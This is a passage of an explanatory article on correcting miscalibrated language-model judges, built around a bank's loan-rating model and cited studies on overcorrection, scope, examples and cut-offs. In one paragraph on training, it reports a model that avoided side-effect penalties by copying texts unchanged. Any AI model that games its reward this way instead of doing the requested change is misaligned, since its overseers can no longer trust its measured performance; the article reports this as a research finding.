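| Shift needed to reach the stated rate | 0.84 | 0.37 |
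| Actual shift | 2.89 | 0.34 |
| d′ before | −0.06 | 0.21 |

Maximising accuracy does not explain the difference, because it should have led both models to answer yes every time. Both were so poor at telling cases apart that a constant yes would have been the most accurate policy for either, and the grader's higher base rate favoured that policy even more. Judging one case at a time does not explain the difference either, because both models worked that way.

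Grok and the grader differed in how far the message moved their thresholds. It moved Grok's 3.4 times as far as necessary and the grader's about 0.9 times as far as necessary. Even with its high starting point, the grader would have called about 99% of the steps sound if it had overshot by the same multiple as Grok.

The messages differed in ways that could matter if models treat them as hints. Grok's feedback described a much larger gap and also covered its weights, whereas the grader did just as well with only the overall rates. But the size of the gap alone doesn't explain the collapse, because Weller and Barkett report no collapse for the two credit models that were even further from the historical rate.

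Differences between models are therefore probably part of the answer. Huang and Zhang found almost no relation between how easily a user's stated opinion moved a model and how easily a challenge without an opinion did. Across ten models, the two rankings had an average correlation of −0.01. GPT-5-mini's reversal rate, for example, rose 38 points after an opinion but only 5 after a mild challenge. Stating a target rate and merely calling the model too strict may likewise affect different models, so Grok's reaction to one wording is a poor guide to how another model, or even Grok itself, would react to a different one.

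The grader can overshoot too. On the balanced set of web actions, its verdicts moved by almost 39 points although it had hardly any rate gap. The gap that Murugaboopathy and colleagues measured on the labelled sample for that test was less than twice its standard error of 3.4 points, or below 6.8 points. If the message reported that gap, the grader moved at least five times as far as the message called for. If the message came from the original sample of web actions, where the gap was 84 points, it practically told the grader that every action was right. In either case, the same model with the same kind of message went from a near-perfect correction on one task to a severe overcorrection on another.

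The credit study offers no direct comparison, because GPT-5.4-mini already approved 68% of the applicants there and had almost nothing to correct. An experiment could provide one by swapping the two models' tasks. Grok would grade reasoning steps with a stated gap of 8 points. GPT-5.4-mini would rate loans under an instruction that made its approval rate start near 37.5%, and would then be told that the rate should be 70%. If Grok also overshot on the reasoning steps, its tendency to overreact would be the more likely cause. If GPT-5.4-mini approved nearly everyone, the more likely cause would be the loans, the size of the gap or the wording of the feedback.

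## Why a correction spreads to cases that did not need it

Grok's approval rate moved much further than the feedback it received called for. A correction of the right size can also go wrong when the model applies it to cases the writer did not have in mind. The scope of a correction is the set of cases whose verdicts it should change. People who write feedback usually have a scope in mind but often don't state it.

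### Three readings of one remark

Suppose the bank asked its model to be less harsh about late payments, and the change went too far. Each late payment now lowers a rating by 2 points, when it should lower it by 6. The bank adds a sentence to the prompt: "You are too lenient on late payments."

The narrowest reading of the remark is that the model should deduct 4 more points for each late payment and change nothing else. But the model could treat late payments as one example of debt trouble and become stricter about high monthly debts too. Or it could take the remark to mean that it is too lenient in general, and lower every rating. The table shows how three applicants' ratings might change under each reading.

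| Applicant | Narrow reading | Broader reading | Broadest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two late payments | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| No late payments, high monthly debts | 0 | −4 | −8 |
| No late payments, low monthly debts | 0 | 0 | −8 |

The first applicant loses 8 points under all three readings. If the bank checked its correction only on applicants like this one, it would conclude that the correction had worked. The readings differ only for applicants without late payments, whom the remark doesn't mention.

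The broadest reading has the same effect as a higher threshold, so a remark about one cue can lower the approval rate for everybody. But a broader reading is sometimes right, because a bank whose model ignored every sign of debt trouble could write the same sentence and hope the model would generalise from it.

Murugaboopathy and colleagues gave a grader feedback about its strictness, and it became too lenient on kinds of steps that needed no correction. The grader may have applied the feedback too broadly. But the feedback also included the overall rates, so the grader may have been responding to those.

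### People who follow instructions

Behavioural psychologists have studied what happens when people keep following an instruction that no longer fits. Kissi, Harte and colleagues (2020), in *The rule-based insensitivity effect*, describe a typical experiment:

1. The experimenter tells one group that pressing the space bar quickly earns points. A second group has to discover this by trial and error.
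2. About halfway through, the task changes, so that only slow pressing earns points.
3. The experimenter compares how well the two groups adapt.

Steven Hayes and colleagues reported in 1986 that people following an instruction respond less to such changes, and others have since used this effect to explain problems such as addiction and depression. The evidence is weaker than this use suggests. Kissi and colleagues screened 1,464 records and found 21 eligible studies, 11 of which allowed a comparison with an uninstructed group. The instructed groups were more likely to continue the old behaviour after the change. But none of the 11 studies had checked that the uninstructed group was a suitable comparison, so Kissi and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

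Instructions also have advantages over experience. According to *Follow, Flex, and Flout* (2025), people usually learn a behaviour faster from rules than from experiencing its consequences, and rules work better when those consequences are remote or complex. For example, the health benefits of giving up smoking come too late to compete with the immediate reward of a cigarette. Loan defaults also appear months or years after the decision, so the bank has good reason to give its model an instruction.

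The bank's model is even less able to detect an outdated instruction than the people in these experiments, who at least stopped earning points when the task changed. The model receives the same instruction with every application and no sign that applicants have changed, unless the bank adds one to the prompt.

### People who correct for a suspected bias

People who try to remove a bias from their own judgment have to guess how large it is. In Richard Petty and Duane Wegener's flexible correction model, a person who suspects a bias forms a theory of its direction and size, then adjusts the judgment accordingly. This can create the opposite bias if they overestimate the original, introduce a bias if there was none, or make the existing bias worse if they mistake its direction.

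*Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (Petty, Wegener and White, 1998) tested the theory on students at Ohio State University. The students first read an interview in which a speaker either praised Ohio State's students or rated them below those of a rival university. They then read a speech by the same person in favour of a new exam that everyone would have to pass to graduate. Before asking the students for their opinion of the exam, the experimenters warned half of them not to let their feelings about the speaker influence their answer.

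In the first experiment, with 120 students, those who weren't warned tended to like the proposal more when they liked the speaker. Among those who were warned, this tendency disappeared and even reversed slightly.

The second experiment, with 56 students, also varied how carefully students read the speech. Some learned that the exam might start the following year, which gave them a reason to pay attention. The others learned that it was ten years away, and they had to remember a seven-digit number while reading. Without a warning, the speaker's likability hardly influenced the careful readers. On a scale from −16 to 16, they rated the exam at 9.00 after the likable speaker and 8.43 after the dislikable one. They had almost no bias to correct, but the warning made them correct anyway, and the dislikable speaker became more persuasive than the likable one.

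The size of this reversal is very uncertain because each condition had only about seven students. The warning also had a larger effect after the dislikable speaker. Across careful and careless readers, it raised the average rating after that speaker from 7.21 to 11.64, but lowered the average after the likable speaker only from 10.57 to 9.29, and this smaller change could be due to chance.

The warning had no effect on the opinions of students who took part in the second experiment after the rival university's football team beat Ohio State's. These students, whom Petty and colleagues analysed separately, also reported making less effort to ignore their feelings about the speaker. Petty and colleagues suggest that people may not correct for a strong dislike, perhaps because it seems justified to them.

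A prompt such as "Do not be biased against applicants with late payments" resembles this warning. It names a factor but not the size of the bias, so the size of any correction depends on what the model assumes. If the model has no such bias, the prompt could make it favour applicants with late payments.

### A few untypical questions

Correct feedback can also mislead people when it comes from cases unlike those they judge later. *Overconfidence* (Pulford and Colman, 1997) describes a 1987 experiment in which Hal Arkes and colleagues varied how difficult the practice questions in a test seemed. People who thought they were doing well but learned that they were doing badly overcompensated and became underconfident. Similar news had less effect on the confidence of people who already knew they were doing badly.

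The feedback accurately described the practice questions. The mistake was to conclude "I am usually wrong" from "I was wrong about these questions". A bank could cause the same mistake by putting only its model's most surprising errors in the prompt as examples.

People do not always overreact in this way. Pulford and Colman asked 150 students 20 general knowledge questions each and gave half of them the right answer after every question. The answers had no significant effect on how well the students' confidence matched their accuracy. The effects of training can also spread too little. In a 1980 experiment that Pulford and Colman summarise, detailed feedback made people's confidence more realistic, but the improvement carried over to only some other tasks. That experiment had 12 participants, all acquaintances of the experimenters.

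### Feedback that applies only sometimes

Language models have the same difficulty with remarks such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss". Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, gave an early statement of the problem and measured it. They collected 100 pieces of feedback, half of which they wrote themselves and half of which GPT-4 generated. Each applied only in some situations. One, for example, asked for code without explanations in answers to specific Python questions. They tested each piece of feedback on three kinds of prompt:

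- **In scope:** a request to write a basic queue class in Python.
- **Near scope:** a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing.
- **Out of scope:** a question about when the Haitian revolution began.

Stephan and colleagues put the feedback in the prompt of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and told the model to apply it only where relevant. They then compared each answer with the one the model gave without the feedback. They used GPT-4 to judge most of these comparisons and simple rules, such as length checks, for the rest.

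Adherence is the average improvement on in-scope prompts, where 1 is the best possible score. Spread is the average change in either direction on the other two kinds of prompt, where 0 is best. The table shows four of the six methods that Stephan and colleagues compared.

| Method | Adherence | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
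| Training on in-scope preferences only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Training on all three kinds of prompt | 0.56 | 0.15 |

With the feedback in the prompt, the model changed its answers to irrelevant prompts about three quarters as much as its answers to relevant ones, despite the instruction to be selective. Because spread counts changes in either direction, part of it could be random variation between answers. But one of the other training methods had a spread of only 0.13, so chance probably explains only a small part of the 0.50 spread with feedback in the prompt.

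Having the model first reason about whether the feedback was relevant halved the spread, but also reduced adherence by 41%. If the reasoning had only weakened the model's response to the feedback by 41% on every prompt, the spread would have fallen to 0.30, not much above the actual 0.25. So most of the reduction came from a weaker response to the feedback in general, and only a little from better judgment about where it applied.

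Stephan and colleagues also averaged adherence and 1 minus spread to get an overall score. Feedback in the prompt scored 0.59 and the version with reasoning scored 0.58, not much better than the 0.50 that a model ignoring all feedback would have scored. The method in the last row of the table scored 0.71.

That method, called C3PO, turns one sentence of feedback into training data. GPT-4 writes in-scope prompts, to which the feedback applies, and others that only seem related to it. Unrelated prompts come from an existing collection. The model answers all of them, then revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback. Training makes the model prefer the revised answers to the originals and keep its original answers on the other prompts.

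The bank cannot use this method in a prompt, because the method changes the model's parameters. But the bank can use the same three kinds of test case. To check a correction about late payments, it would need applicants with late payments, applicants with other signs of debt trouble, and applicants with neither. The figures may not apply to a current model, since Mistral-7B is small and several generations old.

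### Changes that nobody requested

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, later separated the two ways in which a change can go wrong. Miscalibration means that the model moves too far or not far enough in the requested direction. A side effect is movement in some other direction. They measure these as

miscalibration = error in the requested direction / size of the requested change,

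side effects = movement at right angles to the request / total movement.

The bank could apply the same measures to its model's weights, which were originally −15 points for a late payment and +3 points for each $6,000 of savings. Suppose the bank asks the model to change the first weight to −6 and leave the second alone, but the weights become −10 and +1. The late-payment weight moved 5 of the requested 9 points, so miscalibration is 4/9, or 0.44. The savings weight moved 2 points, though the bank requested no change. The total movement is √(5² + 2²), or about 5.4 points, so the side effects are 2/5.4, or 0.37.

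Chang and colleagues asked models to rewrite texts, for example to make them slightly more formal and much longer. They used fixed formulas to measure each text's reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each of the 2,048 requests in the main test asked for changes to three of these four attributes.

Larger models came closer to the requested amount. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to 0.455 for the version with 70 billion. But side effects hardly improved with size. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters did best on this measure and still had a median of 0.718, which means a text moves about as far in unrequested directions as in the requested one.

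This median overstates how often models changed something they should have left alone. If a user asks for a longer and more formal text and the model only makes it longer, part of that change counts as a side effect, because the model has changed the requested attributes in the wrong proportions. Every request involved changing three attributes, so this could happen often.

When users asked Llama 3.3 to make a text harder to read and said nothing about formality, it tended to make the text more formal as well. Difficult texts are often formal, and the model seems to have treated the two attributes as one. Its median total error was 0.404 when asked to move both attributes in the same direction and 0.535 when asked to move them in opposite directions. Late payments and low credit scores also tend to go together, so a remark about one could change how a model treats the other.

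Better prompts reduced miscalibration much more than they reduced side effects. For the smallest of these Llama models, adding specific instructions and dropping the request to change nothing else reduced miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. Side effects stayed high with every wording, although combining direct instructions with "don't change anything else" reduced them somewhat. Asking the model to change nothing else therefore seems to limit the wanted change along with the unwanted ones, much as the reasoning step did in the experiment by Stephan and colleagues.

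The small model could produce better rewrites, but it rarely did. When Chang and colleagues generated four versions of each text and kept the one closest to the goal, median side effects fell to 0.673, lower than in any single attempt by a larger model. This method requires a way to score each version, which the bank lacks for loan verdicts because it does not know in advance who will repay.

Chang and colleagues also trained the small model on a simpler task with only two attributes, where most requests concerned just one. When they rewarded it only for avoiding side effects, average side effects fell from 0.147 to 0.025, but miscalibration rose from 0.986 to 1.463. A model can avoid all side effects by copying the text unchanged, which this one did with 13% of the texts before training. A reward based on total error reduced miscalibration to 0.294 but left side effects at 0.160. A low figure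 for side effects is therefore meaningful only if the model has also made the requested change.

### Shorter answers with fewer warnings

Sometimes a correction spreads because the requested change leaves no room for something else. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, trained a model to write shorter and less formatted answers in Korean, which cut the median length from more than 1,300 characters to about 150. The training examples had been chosen for style, but the model also gave fewer warnings about investment risks, such as that investors may lose their money. The share of required warnings that appeared fell from 27.6% to 6.1%, as measured by the stricter of two automatic detectors.

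To test whether brevity was the cause, Han put a target length in the prompts of both the original and the trained model. At 200 characters or fewer, the two no longer differed measurably in how many warnings they gave. At 400 characters or more, the gap was 3 to 5 points, compared with about 22 points without a target length. So most of the loss of warnings came from the shorter length, and asking for brevity in the prompt was enough to cause it.

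Han could not verify from the records which model produced which answers in this part of the experiment, and the two detectors agreed much better on some models' answers than on others'. Still, the result suggests a fault that a test of scope could miss. The model applied the request for shorter answers exactly where it should have, but it also dropped the warnings from those answers.

### Corrections that outlive the fault

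Like the students who corrected for a bias that wasn't there, a developer may add an instruction to correct a model's fault, then leave the instruction in place after switching to a model without that fault.

According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, developers wrote emphatic instructions to use tools because earlier models used them too rarely. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model), so they may use tools too often with these instructions. The guide recommends replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...".

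It also recommends removing instructions such as "If in doubt, use [tool]" and replacing general defaults with a condition, such as using the tool when it would improve the model's understanding of the problem. Adding a condition limits when an instruction applies, while removing the capital letters makes it less forceful. An instruction may need only one of these changes.

The guide describes a similar problem with Claude Fable 5.1. This model already uses less formatting than earlier models, so an instruction against excessive formatting can remove structure that the content needs. Anthropic gives no figures for these effects and warns developers to test advice about one model before applying it to another.

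Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes how the company found this fault in its coding agent, Claude Code. The system prompt had told the model to write no comments in code by default and never more than one short line. Older models had often written incorrect comments, so the rule prevented a common error, but it was wrong for very complex code and for users who wanted more documentation. The new prompt tells the model to match the surrounding code, including how many comments it has.

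The old instructions also contradicted each other. In transcripts of its staff's work, Anthropic found requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", because the system prompt, the user and other files each supplied instructions. The model could usually infer what the user wanted, but resolving the conflict took extra reasoning.

Anthropic removed more than 80% of the system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. This suggests that the models didn't need most of that text for the tasks in those evaluations. It doesn't show that the text was harmful, which would require evidence that performance improved without it. Anthropic also moved some of the removed instructions, such as those for reviewing code, into separate files that the agent opens when it needs them.

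### Reasons or rules

Explaining the purpose of an instruction can convey its scope. Anthropic's guide contrasts "NEVER use ellipses" with a version explaining that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and cannot pronounce ellipses. The model can infer from this reason that the rule also covers other symbols with no pronunciation, but not ellipses in a file that won't be read aloud.

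The two largest developers now rely more on explanations in the documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organises its guidance around five values, on the grounds that more capable models need judgment in cases their instructions don't cover. Anthropic still keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases, and OpenAI still sets firm boundaries within which its models use their judgment.

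Rules have the advantage of being predictable and easy to check. If the bank writes "Deduct 6 points for each late payment", it can measure how much the model deducts and see whether it is 6 points. No measurement can show whether the model has complied with an instruction like "Treat late payments as seriously as they deserve". Rules also make it easier to explain a rejection to an applicant.

Reasons can also cause the spread they are supposed to prevent. Suppose the bank explains that late payments matter because they are a sign of poor control over money. The model may then look for other signs of poor control, such as frequent changes of address, and count those against applicants too. Some of these signs may not predict repayment, and others may be proxies for age or another protected attribute. The reason "each late payment lowers the chance of repayment by 6 points" is less risky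 because it contains no general idea for the model to extend.

There is little evidence on either side of this dispute. Claude Code's shorter prompt is the closest thing to a test of judgment against rules, but Anthropic changed many things at once. The new instruction about comments also gives no reason. It is still a rule, but it refers the model to the code it is working on instead of prescribing the same answer everywhere.

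In Han's results, a version of the model that apparently had the disclosure requirements in its prompt gave 94.1% of the required warnings, compared with 27.6% for the original model. But when Han generated the training texts, the instruction "do not write in Chinese" did not reduce the share of texts with stray foreign characters at all. Blocking those characters in the software that selects each token reduced the share from 17.1% to zero. So a rule in a prompt may fail completely, but if the rule is precise enough, software can detect violations and sometimes prevent them.

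A direct test would give a model the same correction with and without a reason. The bank could compare three versions of its sentence about late payments:

- **Rule:** "Deduct 6 points for each late payment."
- **Rule with a limit:** "Deduct 6 points for each late payment, and rate everything else as before."
- **Rule with a reason:** "Deduct 6 points for each late payment, because each one lowers the chance of repayment by 6 points."

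It would then measure the deduction for a late payment and the ratings of applicants with no late payments. If the limit works on loans as "don't change anything else" did on texts, the second version will preserve those ratings but leave the deduction further from 6 points. If the reason helps the model apply the correction only to late payments, the third version will preserve the ratings just as well without weakening the correction.

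## Forms of feedback compared

Suppose the bank has fixed how its model treats late payments, so that each one now correctly lowers a rating by 6 points. The model still has two faults. An extra $1,000 of savings raises a rating by 0.5 points instead of the correct 1.5, and the model approves 38% of applicants although 70% would repay.

These faults need different repairs. Ana has one late payment and $12,000 in savings. Ben has no late payments and $2,000 in savings, but is otherwise the same. For these two facts, the model adds 0 points to Ana's rating (−6 + 6) and 1 point to Ben's. With the right weights, it would add 12 points for Ana and 3 for Ben. A lower threshold would approve more people, but with the current weights, no threshold could approve Ana and reject Ben. Better weights would put Ana ahead, but the approval rate might still be too low.

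The table shows nine ways to correct the model. The last column shows whether the evidence comes from models, from people or only from reasoning.

| Form | The correction | What the model must work out | Fault it can repair | Likely failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall figure | "You approve 38% of applicants, and 70% repaid." | How far to move, and for whom | Threshold | Goes too far, at worst to one constant answer | Models: conflicting results |
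| Figures by type of case | "You approve 45% of applicants with over $10,000 in savings, and 85% of them repaid." | Whether savings explain the gap | Threshold for each type, and part of a wrong weight | Becomes too lenient on other types | Models: no better than the overall figure in one test |
| Target weights in words | "High savings are a strong sign that an applicant will repay." | How much "strong" means | Weights | Changes little | Models: large gains for some on court cases, small ones on loans |
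| Target weights in numbers | "Each extra $1,000 of savings raises the chance of repayment by 1.5 points." | How to combine the number with the other facts | Weights | Applies the number unevenly | People: mostly helped. Models: one test, with models from 2024 |
| Contrasting pair | "With $12,000 in savings, approve. The same applicant with $2,000, reject." | How much the difference matters | Weights | Copies a verdict, or only moves the threshold | Models: indirect and conflicting |
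| Reason with its scope | "Savings matter because borrowers can draw on them after losing a job. Change nothing else." | What else the reason covers | Weights | Spreads too far, or weakens the wanted change | Models: indirect |
| Recent verdicts | "You approved 8 of the last 20 applicants, and the target is 70%." | Whether those 20 were typical | Threshold | Evens out the count at the next applicant's expense | Models: repeated questions only. People: asylum judges |
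| Batch to rank | "Rank these 20 applicants from most to least likely to repay." | The order | Threshold, if software approves the top share | Result depends on who else is in the batch | Mostly reasoning |
| Cut-off outside the model | No message. Software approves ratings of 45 or more instead of 60. | Nothing | Threshold | Leaves the order as wrong as before | Arithmetic, and partial tests with models |

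None of these corrections reliably improves discrimination. Better weights help only to the extent that wrong weights caused the poor discrimination. If the model misreads applications or rates them inconsistently, the bank needs better inputs, several ratings per application or a different model.

### Contrasting pairs near the boundary

A contrasting pair consists of two similar applicants with opposite right answers. If they differ only in savings, the model can infer that savings determined the answer and roughly estimate the weight of savings from the size of the difference. The pair also shows where the boundary lies for similar applicants.

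The experiment closest to such pairs is in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Yao and colleagues wrote 65 requests for refunds, warranty repairs and similar claims under nine public policies, such as Airbnb's. All were close calls, which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. The prompt also contained three past cases, each a near-copy of the request with a few facts changed so that the policy called for approval or denial. Yao and colleagues varied the decision recorded for these past cases. The table shows how often the model approved the new request.

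| Facts of the past cases | Recorded as approved | No decision recorded | Recorded as denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for approval | 40.0% | 34.6% | 6.4% |
| Call for denial | 76.7% | 58.5% | 32.1% |

The model's approval rate was 39 percentage points higher when the recorded decisions were approvals than when they were denials, so the model tended to copy the decisions. The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. For example, a request from a guest whose hot water ran out after ten minutes looked like a minor inconvenience next to past cases in which guests had no water at all.

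When the recorded decisions were correct, the two effects almost cancelled out. The model approved 40.0% of requests after three justified approvals and 32.1% after three justified denials, compared with 51.5% without any past cases.

Of six Claude and GPT models, only Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna clearly copied recorded decisions. Yao and colleagues detected no such tendency in the two largest, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. But the facts of undecided past cases shifted all six models in the opposite direction, by 13 to 41 points. A large model may therefore become stricter with ordinary applicants if the bank shows it a very strong applicant as an example of whom to approve.

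The three past cases always came from the same side, so the experiment included no contrasting pair. One case from each side might balance the effect of the facts if both are equally close to the new applicant, but nobody has tested this.

Two other studies differ on whether examples near the boundary help. Datta and Prahallad (2026), in *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, had Claude Sonnet 5 predict which of 2,000 credit card clients would default. The prompt included 12 labelled examples, half of them defaulters. In one condition, the examples were clients whose risk was hardest for a conventional classifier to predict. The model identified 47% of defaulters with random examples, but only 35% with the hard ones.

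The hard examples seem to have moved the threshold. Based on the reported scores, the share of clients the model flagged as defaulters fell from about 20% to about 13%, while d′ stayed at about 1.1. The model's stated probabilities also ranked clients about as well as before. A bank that approves too few people might welcome this change, but it would not correct the weight the model gives to savings.

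Ambati, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) found in *MarginSel* that hard examples helped. They asked a model to list every label that might fit a new text, then chose examples for which it had listed the same labels. On three text classification tasks, this raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 2 to 7 points compared with random examples. For two small models, examples chosen only for their similarity to the new text often did about as well as those chosen only for difficulty. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) likewise found that models behave much like trained classifiers when the examples are highly relevant to the new case.

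The studies differ in two ways that could explain the conflict. First, Ambati and colleagues chose new examples for every text, whereas Datta and Prahallad showed the same 12 clients each time. Second, an ambiguous sentence can still have a right label, while a client with a 50% risk of default may default or not by chance. In a credit dataset, the outcomes of the examples nearest the boundary are therefore the least informative.

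This is a problem for pairs taken from loan records. Suppose two applicants differ only by $4,000 in savings, and the one with less has a 70% chance of repaying while the other has a 76% chance. If one repays and the other defaults, there is a 42% chance that the one with less savings repaid. Training on such a pair would wrongly teach the model to favor the applicant with less savings. If the applicants differ by $20,000 and their chances are 50% and 80%, the risk falls to 20%.

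The bank should therefore write its pairs from the target policy instead of picking them by outcome. It should also include pairs in which a small difference in savings does not change the verdict, so that the model does not learn that savings always decide it. Both recommendations are based only on reasoning.

A warning that examples may be wrong only partly solves the problem. When Yao and colleagues told DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria took precedence, the effect of the recorded decisions fell from 39 to 22 points. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested a similar warning on judges that used an incomplete record to check whether documents were up to date. Gemini and GPT-5.5 again caught most or all of the errors that the record had led them to miss, but their false alarms also returned. They seem to have switched from relying on the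 record to relying on the texts, without weighing one against the other.

### Weights as numbers

Numbers leave less room for interpretation than words such as "strong". In the human experiments, people mostly benefited from numerical information about the cues, provided they could tell its direction. A model must both understand the numbers and add up the effects of all the cues in the same way for every applicant.

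*One for All* (Wang, Zhang and Mu, 2025) tested numerical weights on a task in which models rated suppliers as good, fair, average or poor. One prompt only named the criteria, while another also gave their weights, such as 56.50% for profit margin and 26.22% for delivery. Adding labelled examples improved results with both prompts, but more with the weighted one.

The weights contained information the models could hardly have guessed. A late delivery counted for 7.46% and an on-time delivery for only 4.45%, so suppliers earned more points for being late. Numbers may therefore help most where the target policy contradicts common sense. The test used models from 2024, and a current model may need less help with the arithmetic.

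The right answers in the supplier task also seem to have come from the same weighting scheme as the numbers in the prompt. If so, a few lines of code could have produced every rating without error. A bank that can write down its whole formula has little reason to ask a language model to apply it. Numbers in the prompt are more useful when the model must combine a few known weights with facts that no formula covers, such as an applicant's explanation for a missed payment.

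Naming the important cues without giving numbers or directions may have no effect. When Datta and Prahallad told Claude Sonnet 5 which facts mattered most to the classifier, neither its ranking of clients nor the share of defaulters it caught changed significantly. Telling it to act as a trained classifier did not help either.

Leaving out the 15 less important facts had more effect, raising the share of defaulters caught from 47% to 54%. But the ranking hardly improved, and the model flagged about 23% of clients instead of 20%, so much of this gain may also come from a lower threshold for flagging.

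The bank's numbers do not have to be exact. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) analyses a rule with four criteria, each marked good, neutral or bad. The rule approves a case only if the good marks outweigh the bad ones under every weighting that gives each criterion at least a minimum share. Suppose three good marks should outweigh one bad mark, but two good marks and a neutral one should not. Any minimum above one sixth and up to one fifth gives this result, and the choice within that range affects no decision. A bank that is unsure whether savings deserve 1.4 or 1.6 points could likewise check whether the difference changes any verdicts.

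If the bank had no past outcomes, it could also ask a language model which of two cues matters more, and calculate weights from many such answers. In *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), software that combined separate verdicts on each criterion was up to 5.79% more accurate with such weights than with equal weights. The number of comparisons grows quickly, from 10 for five cues to 990 for 45. According to the paper, the model may also lack the knowledge to weigh criteria in specialised fields. The bank has repayment records, so it should estimate its weights from those.

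### The model's own recent verdicts

The model has no record of its approvals across separate calls, so the bank could add a tally to each prompt, or a list of the last 20 applicants with the model's decisions. Either would show the model that it approves too few people and, later, whether its approval rate has changed.

Some evidence suggests that models use such a history. *B-score* (Vo, Taesiri and colleagues, 2025) asked eight models the same question 30 times, either in separate conversations or in one long conversation that showed the earlier answers. When asked for a random digit, GPT-4o said 7 about 70% of the time in separate conversations, but chose each digit about equally often in the long one.

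| Type of question | Share of GPT-4o's favourite answer, separate conversations | Share of the same answer, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 77% | 29% |
| Personal preference | 89% | 68% |
| Hard factual question | 68% | 39% |

For easy factual questions, the share hardly changed. For random choices, the model was supposed to spread its answers. Spreading them is less clearly an improvement on hard factual questions, because the right answer was the same on every turn. The favourite answer was often wrong, so switching could help, but seeing its own history gave the model no new facts about the question.

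Deciding a borderline loan is more like answering a hard question than picking a random digit. With a history of rejections in the prompt, the model might approve the next applicant just for variety. It might also approve about half of all applicants instead of 70%, because the models in this experiment, which had no other target, moved towards equal shares. Foster's models did have a target, and they missed it even when shown their earlier choices.

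Human judges have a similar problem. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) cites research on asylum decisions in which an approval made the next approval less likely. The order of cases should not matter, so judges probably denied some applicants because they had approved the previous one.

Earlier ratings can also influence later ones directly. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes how a judge's previous score can remain in the prompt when it scores a revised version of the same text. If the bank asks its model to reconsider an application, the bank should decide whether to include the old rating in the prompt. Hiding it makes the second rating more independent, although in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, hiding a model's first answer also made the model more likely to change that answer.

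A short tally is also statistically noisy. If 70% of all applicants are good, the number of good ones among 20 typically varies between 10 and 18. A model that has approved 10 of the last 20 may have been too strict, or it may have seen a weak group. The bank can tell which by looking at hundreds of cases, so it should monitor the approval rate and leave the history out of the prompt. This advice rests mainly on reasoning, because no experiment here gave a model its past verdicts on different applicants.

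### Ranking a batch

With 20 applications in one prompt, the model can compare the applicants. The bank then does not need to tell it how strict to be, because the model ranks the applicants and software approves the top 14.

Datta and Prahallad had Claude Sonnet 5 assess clients in batches of 20, asking for a prediction and a probability for each client instead of a ranking. The model flagged about 20% of clients as defaulters, close to the true rate of 22%, even though half of its labelled examples were defaulters. The researchers did not repeat the test with one client per call, so we can't tell whether batching helped.

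There is reason to expect the cases in a batch to affect one another. Every other applicant is a past case without a recorded decision, and such cases shifted all six Claude and GPT models in Yao and colleagues' experiment. Yao and colleagues also cite research in which models gave documents lower relevance scores when those documents followed highly relevant ones. An average applicant might therefore get a low rating because others in the batch are strong.

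A ranking should be less affected by this than separate verdicts, because it only has to show who is stronger. The bank could also shuffle the applicants and average several rankings to reduce the effect of position. Ranking 1,000 applicants in batches of 20 takes 50 calls, so five shuffled rounds take 250. This is also an inference, because none of these studies compared the methods.

A fixed quota creates errors because some batches contain more good applicants than others. If software always approves exactly 70%, some verdicts can be wrong even when the ranking is perfect. On average, this adds about 1.6 errors per batch of 20, or 8% of verdicts. The rate falls to about 3.7% for batches of 100 and about 1.2% for batches of 1,000.

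The bank could avoid small quotas by including the same few reference applicants in every batch and approving everyone who ranks above a chosen reference applicant. It would still have to explain to rejected applicants why their result depended on a comparison with strangers. And since a ranking uses the model's existing weights, Ben would still rank above Ana.

### Moving the cut-off outside the model

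The bank's model already returns a rating from 0 to 100, so the bank can ignore its verdicts and apply its own cut-off:

1. Collect the ratings of the 1,000 past applicants from an unchanged prompt.
2. Sort them from highest to lowest.
3. Find the rating of the 700th applicant.
4. Approve future applicants with at least that rating.

This guarantees an approval rate of 70% on the test data, unless many applicants share the same rating. If 200 of them have a rating of exactly 60, for example, moving the cut-off past 60 changes the approval rate by 20 points at once. The bank can then ask for finer ratings or average several ratings per applicant.

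This method cannot overcorrect as Grok did, because the model never receives the 70% figure. It can go wrong only if the bank chooses a bad cut-off or the applicants change. If the ratings separate applicants as well as the verdicts did, the method would cut the errors in the bank's original test from 338 to about 146.

The cut-off does nothing about savings, but software can correct their weight too. Since the model gives 1 point too little for each $1,000, the bank can add that point to the rating. Ana's rating rises by 12 points and Ben's by 2, which restores the right order. More generally, the bank can fit a logistic regression to past outcomes:

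chance of repayment = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·rating + s·savings)).

The number a raises or lowers every estimate, b makes the ratings more or less extreme, and s adds the missing effect of savings. Without the savings term, this method is called Platt scaling. Because the result is a probability, the bank can set the cut-off by comparing the cost of a default with the cost of losing a customer.

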